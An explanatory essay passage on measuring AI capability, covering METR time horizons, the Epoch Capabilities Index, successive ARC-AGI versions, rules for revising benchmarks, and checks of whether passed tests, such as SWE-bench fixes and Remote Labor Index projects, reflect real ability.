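The number α is higher for more capable systems, and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

t = 2^(α ÷ β).

Suppose a system has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. Its horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and the curve gives these predictions:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
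| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 512 minutes (8.5 hours) | 23% |

The same system's 80% horizon is only 26 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about that figure.

The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long a system can work on its own, as readers often assume. When a system can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the people it times are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours and an experienced colleague could often do faster.

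The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completes about a third, never completes another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

### New tasks, new horizons

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. It then remeasured 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

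| | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones, although neither model had changed. METR describes the new trend as 20% more rapid, but it was the doubling time that fell by about 20%, which makes growth 26% faster. METR concludes that the new tasks probably follow a slightly different pattern of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. The result depends on which tasks METR chooses, even though minutes of human work are a fixed unit.

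Horizon estimates also depend on the statistical method. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They fitted a flexible curve to the same 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

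Some of these problems affect the growth rate less than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes all tasks look too short largely cancels out of the trend because it affects old and new models alike. The trend is still vulnerable to errors that grow with task length. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

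The top of the scale is the hardest to measure because METR needs tasks that a model sometimes fails, and by February it considered even the enlarged set nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She says she doesn't take the exact number literally. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

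Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other times. People typically make about four attempts at each task, so timing 50 tasks of 27 hours each would take 5,400 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Many attempts would fail and provide no completion time.

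In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Once models reach that level, testing people still shows how long a task takes them, but no longer shows how much better a model could do.

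Tasks that depend on judgment raise a separate problem, because a program can't score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results suggest that time horizons measured on checkable tasks overstate what models can do in research more broadly. But a task on which every model scores zero can't distinguish between models any better than a saturated one can, so METR will also need judgment tasks that some models can do.

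### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes a different approach and combines dozens of benchmarks. It relies on item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In the ECI, each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply its scores rise with ability. The expected score is

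1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))).

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it.

A small example shows how the joining works. Let the slope be 1 for two benchmarks, Easy and Hard.

1. An old model scores 50% on Easy, so its ability equals Easy's difficulty. Call both 0.
2. A newer model scores 88% on Easy, which puts its ability at 2.
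3. The newer model scores 12% on Hard, so Hard must be 2 points above it, at 4.
4. The latest model takes only Hard and scores 50%, so its ability is 4.

The old model and the latest one have no test in common, but the newer model shares tests with each, which puts all three on the same scale. Epoch can keep extending the scale as benchmarks saturate, as long as some models have scores on both the old tests and the new ones.

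The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Nguyen and Fithian, an index without an outside unit can include any benchmark but is harder to interpret than a time horizon. Few readers could say what a model scoring 160 can do that one scoring 150 can't.

Joining benchmarks this way also assumes that one kind of ability explains most of the differences between models. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at writing gets a single score that depends on which benchmarks it was tested on. The formula further assumes that a benchmark is equally hard for every model, which is false when some models have had access to the answers or run in a better harness.

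Errors can spread along the chain. Suppose the newer model's real score on Easy was 73%, and leaked answers raised it to 88%. Its true ability is then 1, not 2, which puts both Hard and the latest model at 3. The leak on Easy therefore inflated the latest model's estimated ability, even though that model never took Easy. Faulty tasks can make ability look too low. The formula assumes that scores can approach 100%, so a perfect programmer who scores 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tasks looks only moderately able.

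Averaging over many benchmarks reduces such errors if they are independent, but it doesn't help much if most companies train on the same kinds of questions, because then the errors are all in the same direction. Such an index is useful for following trends, but a prize administrator would have trouble defending a pass mark on it, since a model's estimated ability can change whenever Epoch adds a benchmark.

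### Do new ARC versions move the goalposts?

ARC Prize has replaced its tasks twice and plans to release a fourth version in early 2027. Machines scored low on each version at first and much higher by the end.

| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (best contest entry, 2020) | 88% (o3 preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 3% (o3, spring 2025) | 91.25% (contest winner, 2026) |
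| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (best model at launch) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra with adapter, September 2026) |

The scores in the table come from different hidden sets and spending limits, so they are only roughly comparable. It took about five years for a system to pass 85% on the first version, and about six months for one to approach 100% on the third.

Critics see replacing a beaten benchmark with a harder one as moving the goalposts. For years, people cited ARC as evidence that AI lacked general intelligence, and when systems passed, ARC Prize released a test they couldn't pass. If designers look for tasks that current systems fail, a low score at launch is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence of how far AI has come. The process also has no natural end, because people and machines will probably always differ on some task.

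Chollet replies that no single version was meant to mark the arrival of AGI. He wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, each new version is another attempt to find such tasks, and the goal has not changed. ARC Prize also changed the benchmark because brute-force search could solve many of the first puzzles and models had learned the format.

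His standard is consistent, but it can't serve as a pass mark, because failing to find a task doesn't prove that none exists. A designer with more time or money might find one. The tasks must also be easy for people. The average tester solved only about half of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so a system that fails some of them may be doing as well as an ordinary person.

Both sides can be right if the certificates are narrow. A system that matched people on version 1 still did so after version 2 appeared, so nobody should withdraw that certificate. The goalposts move only if someone promises that passing version 1 means AGI and then changes the promise. To show that version 4 measures the same ability as its predecessors, ARC Prize could run several older models on it and keep the human testing procedure the same. If the older models' ranking changed completely, the new games would probably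 be measuring something else. A fall in their scores would show only that the games were harder.

### Rules for revising a benchmark

Every change to the tasks, grader or human baseline needs a new version number, a date and a published explanation. Every reported score should include the version number. Administrators should leave the old version online, as Epoch and METR did, so that readers can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the test.

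The tasks and the pass mark should both stay fixed during a prize season. If a task turns out to be faulty, the fairest remedy is usually to remove it for everyone and rescore all the entries. This can change the winner, so the administrator should announce before the season who will decide whether a task is faulty. Those people should rule on the task without knowing which teams passed it.

The cost of rescoring old systems depends on what was wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026. One was to a faulty grader, so Epoch could regrade the models' existing answers. The other was to a faulty math problem, which Epoch had to rerun. It reran the problem only on models that had scored above 10% on the tier, which saved money and was unlikely to affect the top of the ranking. A new harness or a new set of tasks requires a full rerun.

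Some models cannot be rerun because the company has withdrawn them, and others take too much work to retest. METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in its trend since 2019 because remeasuring them would have required significant changes to the harness. Administrators can reduce the problem by storing every answer and by running a few models on both the old and new versions of the benchmark before those models are withdrawn. If money is short, rerunning systems from across the range of scores is more useful than rerunning the top ten, because a correction can affect weak and strong systems differently.

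Administrators should state in advance when they will retire a test. Otherwise, companies that sell the test or lead its ranking have a reason to keep it going, while lower-ranked companies have a reason to call it flawed.

> The administrator stops issuing certificates for this version when systems from three developers each pass at least 95% of the sound tasks, when an audit of 50 randomly chosen tasks finds more than three with serious errors, or when hidden tasks become public. Retirement takes effect at the end of the prize season, except after a leak. Earlier certificates remain valid for this version unless the errors or leak affected them.

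A benchmark with errors in 15% of its tasks would fail this audit about 95% of the time, while one with errors in 2% would fail about 2% of the time. The audit has to draw its tasks at random to estimate the error rate for the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only the tasks that models failed, which finds errors efficiently but can't give that rate. Having six experts review each of 50 tasks takes 300 reviews, which is expensive for a small nonprofit but cheap compared with a $700,000 prize that depends on a wrong answer.

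## Checking whether a passed test shows real progress

A system can pass a benchmark using a skill that is useless elsewhere, even if the benchmark has a correct answer key, a secure grader and unseen questions. Construct validity depends partly on whether the system's performance carries over to other tasks. Evaluators can check this by examining how the system reached its answers, altering the tasks, or comparing its score with its performance on real work.

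### How models solved ARC-style puzzles

A correct grid doesn't show which rule the solver had in mind, so Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also asked three models to state the rule. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles in the ARC format, with 30 on each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They judged whether each stated rule was the one the designers intended, a different one that still fit the examples, or one that didn't fit them. They then compared the models with people who had solved the same puzzles in an earlier study.

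In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle of the input. Models receive the colours as digits, and Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the digits that occurred least often and returned the second smallest. This rule happened to give the right answer, but it could fail if somebody recoloured the grid.

The table gives the results for models that received the puzzles as text and could run Python code.

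| Solver | Puzzles solved | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

People relied on shortcuts much less often, but their lead is uncertain because the team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If only correct answers that used the intended rule are counted, o3 solved at most 55% of the puzzles and people solved between 54% and 68%. People also saw coloured pictures, which contain no digits to sort, so the format may explain part of the difference.

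A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. The stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases examined, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the rule produced the grid. Classifying rules also takes a lot of skilled work, and pairs of reviewers agreed on only 85% of a sample.

When the models received images, their accuracy underestimated their understanding. o3 solved 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%, and Gemini solved 6% but stated it for 24%. They often had trouble reading the grid's size from the image.

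The accuracy figures are out of date. By early 2026, leading commercial models solved 84–89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra later came close to 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The shortcut rates describe models from 2025 and may be quite different today. The warning that a correct answer can hide a poor grasp of the rule still seems to apply, since later studies found signs of this in newer models.

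### Asking for the same rule in other ways

The simplest alteration changes only the notation. The digits in ARC puzzles are arbitrary labels, so Beger and colleagues replaced 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark, and so on. GPT-5.2 then did substantially worse on the public puzzles of both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. This suggests that training had fitted the model to the usual digits, although strings of punctuation may also be harder for models to process. Testing it in both notations on puzzles unlike ARC's would help separate the two explanations.

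A follow-up, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models could use a rule in five other ways. They had to

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge which of five new examples follow it;
- make up an example of their own;
- repair a faulty example;
- work back from an output grid to a possible input.

Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles the team made by hand, the range was 1% to 8%.

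Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a solver who passes each test 90% of the time, independently, passes all five only 59% of the time. To measure the rest, the team took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and tested it again. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with five repeats of a single test. Most of the failures in this experiment therefore came from unreliability, and only a small part came from having to use the rule in a new way.

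The study also lacks a human comparison on the five tests. Writing the program was among the hardest tests for the models, and most untrained people couldn't do it, so a model that fails the set may still match ordinary people. The extra tests are more useful for comparing models with each other. For example, Kimi K2.5 solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 in the usual way (63% against 73%) but passed all five tests nearly twice as often (39% against 21%).

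Evaluators can also ask the same question more often. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts, with ten test grids for each. They tested only models with downloadable weights. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

The best model evidently had the rule for some puzzles and lacked it for others, because if its correct answers had fallen at random, it would have solved all ten grids in a puzzle only about 1% of the time. The strict count also lowers scores for small slips. A solver who knows every rule but makes a mistake on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60% of the time.

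Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations, the patterns of numbers a network computes while it works on a puzzle. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar patterns even when their rules differed a lot. This is evidence that the models form real abstractions, although the patterns depended more on the operation than on concepts such as "inside and outside".

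### What a small specialist reveals about a test

In 2026, a 76-million-parameter model scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Nobody would call such a small model generally intelligent, so about a third of the puzzles evidently don't require general intelligence.

The test could still measure something worthwhile. Solving such puzzles may be a real ability that a specialist system can have, just as a chess program can play chess and do nothing else. The other two-thirds of the puzzles may also require more ability, and the 85% pass mark is far above the small model's score. But the first 35 points of any system's score are weak evidence of general ability. If a specialist system ever reached 85%, we could certify that it solves ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but we would need other evidence to certify that it reasons about unfamiliar problems.

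Specialist models can have very uneven results across types of task. Mondorf and colleagues tested VARC, a vision model trained from scratch on generated puzzles. It solved 38.5% of the grids on "inside and outside", more than the 33.8% solved by the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. On "order", it solved 0.1% of the grids, while GPT-OSS-120B solved 16.1%. A benchmark's administrator could train a small specialist model before setting the pass mark and publish its results by type of task. Claims of general ability should then depend mainly on the tasks that the specialist fails.

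### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Maintainers of open-source software review proposed changes and decide which to merge into the official code. Their decisions provide a real-world check on coding benchmarks. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, the flawed but widely used set of bug reports. Nobody told them which changes came from a model and which from a person.

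The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. To adjust for inconsistency in the reviews, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's fixes for 34% of the bugs, its adjusted rate is 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or failed to fix the bug.

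The adjustment depends on 47 human fixes, so the true figure could be from about 54% to 80%. The gap would then be somewhere between 15 and 30 points, which is still large. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked changes for 27 bugs and found one exception, but that sample is too small to rule out many more. The tests can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains.

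The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that models are unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the measured gap is probably out of date. Benchmark scores also rose about 10 points a year faster than merge rates, but METR calls this weak evidence because the result depends on which models METR includes.

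The coding company Cognition has built the maintainers' standard into a benchmark called FrontierCode. Its central question, according to Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *Introducing FrontierCode*, is "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests check what the code does, and maintainers write criteria for each task that cover damage to existing features, code style and the project's conventions.

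Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The next month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, at 49.1%. The benchmark's tasks are deliberately difficult, so this score doesn't measure how well the model does routine programming.

A list of criteria is still only a substitute for the maintainer's decision. Developers can train models to satisfy it, and a change can meet every criterion even if the project doesn't want it. To check for this, Cognition could have maintainers review a random sample of high-scoring changes blind, as METR did, and repeat the review for each new version.

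### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance work offers a broader comparison because someone has already paid for it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 240 projects that professionals had completed in fields including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

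An AI agent gets the same written brief and files as the professional. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The designers had tried detailed lists of criteria for each project, but found that work could satisfy a list and still fall below professional standards.

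In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3% for that model, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. At that sample size, the 95% interval around 41.3% is about six points either way, so chance can't explain the rise.

This is strong evidence that AI progress has carried over to paid work. Some of the gain probably came from fixing basic faults, since 36% of the work in 2025 was incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. The harness may also have helped, because in 2025 GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen.

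The 41.3% applies only to the kinds of remote work that the benchmark covers. The designers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, and the final set covers 23. They left out jobs that involve working in a team or talking to clients, such as tutoring. They also left out back-end programming, which is hard to assess on their website. The first two exclusions probably make the rate too high as an estimate for remote work in general, while the third probably makes it too low, because programming is one of the things AI does best.

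Freelancers sold the benchmark's designers examples of their past work, for an average of $41 each, and supplied the briefs. The designers asked them for any missing information. Real clients are often vaguer than these briefs, and finding out what they want is part of the job. The automation rate also counts a small project as much as a large one. The best agent of 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects, but those accounted for only 1.2% of the total value.

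The Remote Labor Index's human standard also has a weakness, because it treats the original professional's work as successful by definition. A second freelancer with the same brief wouldn't always match that work. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human fixes. If the second freelancer succeeded 70% of the time, an AI's rate of 41.3% would be much closer to human performance than it looks.

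Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. That shows little, because nearly all the AI work failed in 2025, so chance alone would produce about 94% agreement. The designers expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex, so agreement needs to be measured again for the 2026 results. Grading one agent on every project takes about 137 hours at the 2025 pace, and careful grading of better work will probably take longer.

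### Whether a solved problem is progress

Even a plainly correct and useful result can fall short of what people in the field value. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark. The declaration came a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

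The Fields medallists accept that AI can solve major problems (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). Famous problems were good markers of progress because whoever solved one had usually found a new method. If a machine can solve them without producing a method that people can use, a solution no longer shows the same kind of progress.

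Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that understanding matters, but points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. A verified machine proof gives them another result to build on, so by his argument it is progress whatever the company's motive for producing it. Nguyen's employer is competing to produce such proofs, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Many published theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a correct proof of the hypothesis would remove that condition from all of them, even if nobody understood it.

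In the second response, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan argues that universities themselves have long rewarded output by counting papers and citations. This weakens the medallists' standing as critics, but not their claim that the proxy is poor.

Attempting a problem has value too. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those.

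- First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Second differences: 12, 18, 24
- Third differences: 6, 6

The boy found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. He didn't prove the theorem, but he learned a lot. He didn't know that Euler had settled the case of cubes two centuries earlier. A solved problem can still teach people who try it for themselves, though a professional whose career depends on being first has more to lose by working on one.

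The medallists and Nguyen disagree more about what to call progress than about the facts. A certificate can avoid the dispute by stating only that a system proved a particular theorem. The claim that the proof advanced understanding is separate, and mathematicians can test it later by checking whether anyone has used the proof's ideas.

### Naming the follow-up in advance

Checks like these can also lead critics into the opposite error of explaining away every pass. A determined critic can always think of another test. If a capable system has a 10% chance of failing each of ten reasonable follow-ups, it has a 65% chance of failing at least one, and the critic can then cite that failure and ignore the passes. People fail such checks too, as the maintainers' verdicts on human fixes show.

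Critics and developers should therefore agree before the main test which follow-up test will count and what result would show that the ability doesn't carry over. Where possible, people should also take the follow-up test. The table gives examples.

| Claim | Follow-up | Result that counts as failure to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Solves 85% of hidden puzzles | The same puzzles with unfamiliar symbols in place of digits | The system's score falls at least 10 points more than people's |
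| Fixes bugs as well as programmers do | Maintainers review 100 fixes by the system and 100 by people, without knowing which are which | They accept at least 20 points fewer of the system's fixes |
| Does freelance work as well as professionals | 100 new projects, some with vague briefs, that a second freelancer also completes | Clients accept at least 20 points fewer of the system's projects |
| Advanced a field of mathematics | Specialists search later papers for uses of the proof's ideas | They find none after three years |

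The thresholds need to allow for chance. If maintainers accept about 68% of the fixes from both sources, the difference between two groups of 100 fixes has a standard error of 6.6 points, so chance would almost never produce a gap of 20 points. With a threshold of 5 points, many systems that are as good as people would fail.

A system that fails the follow-up test has still passed the original, so the administrator should keep the certificate but narrow its wording, for example from "fixes bugs as well as programmers do" to "writes fixes that pass the project's tests". If the system passes the follow-up, a critic can still propose a harder one, but before anyone runs the new test, the critic should publish what result would count as failure.
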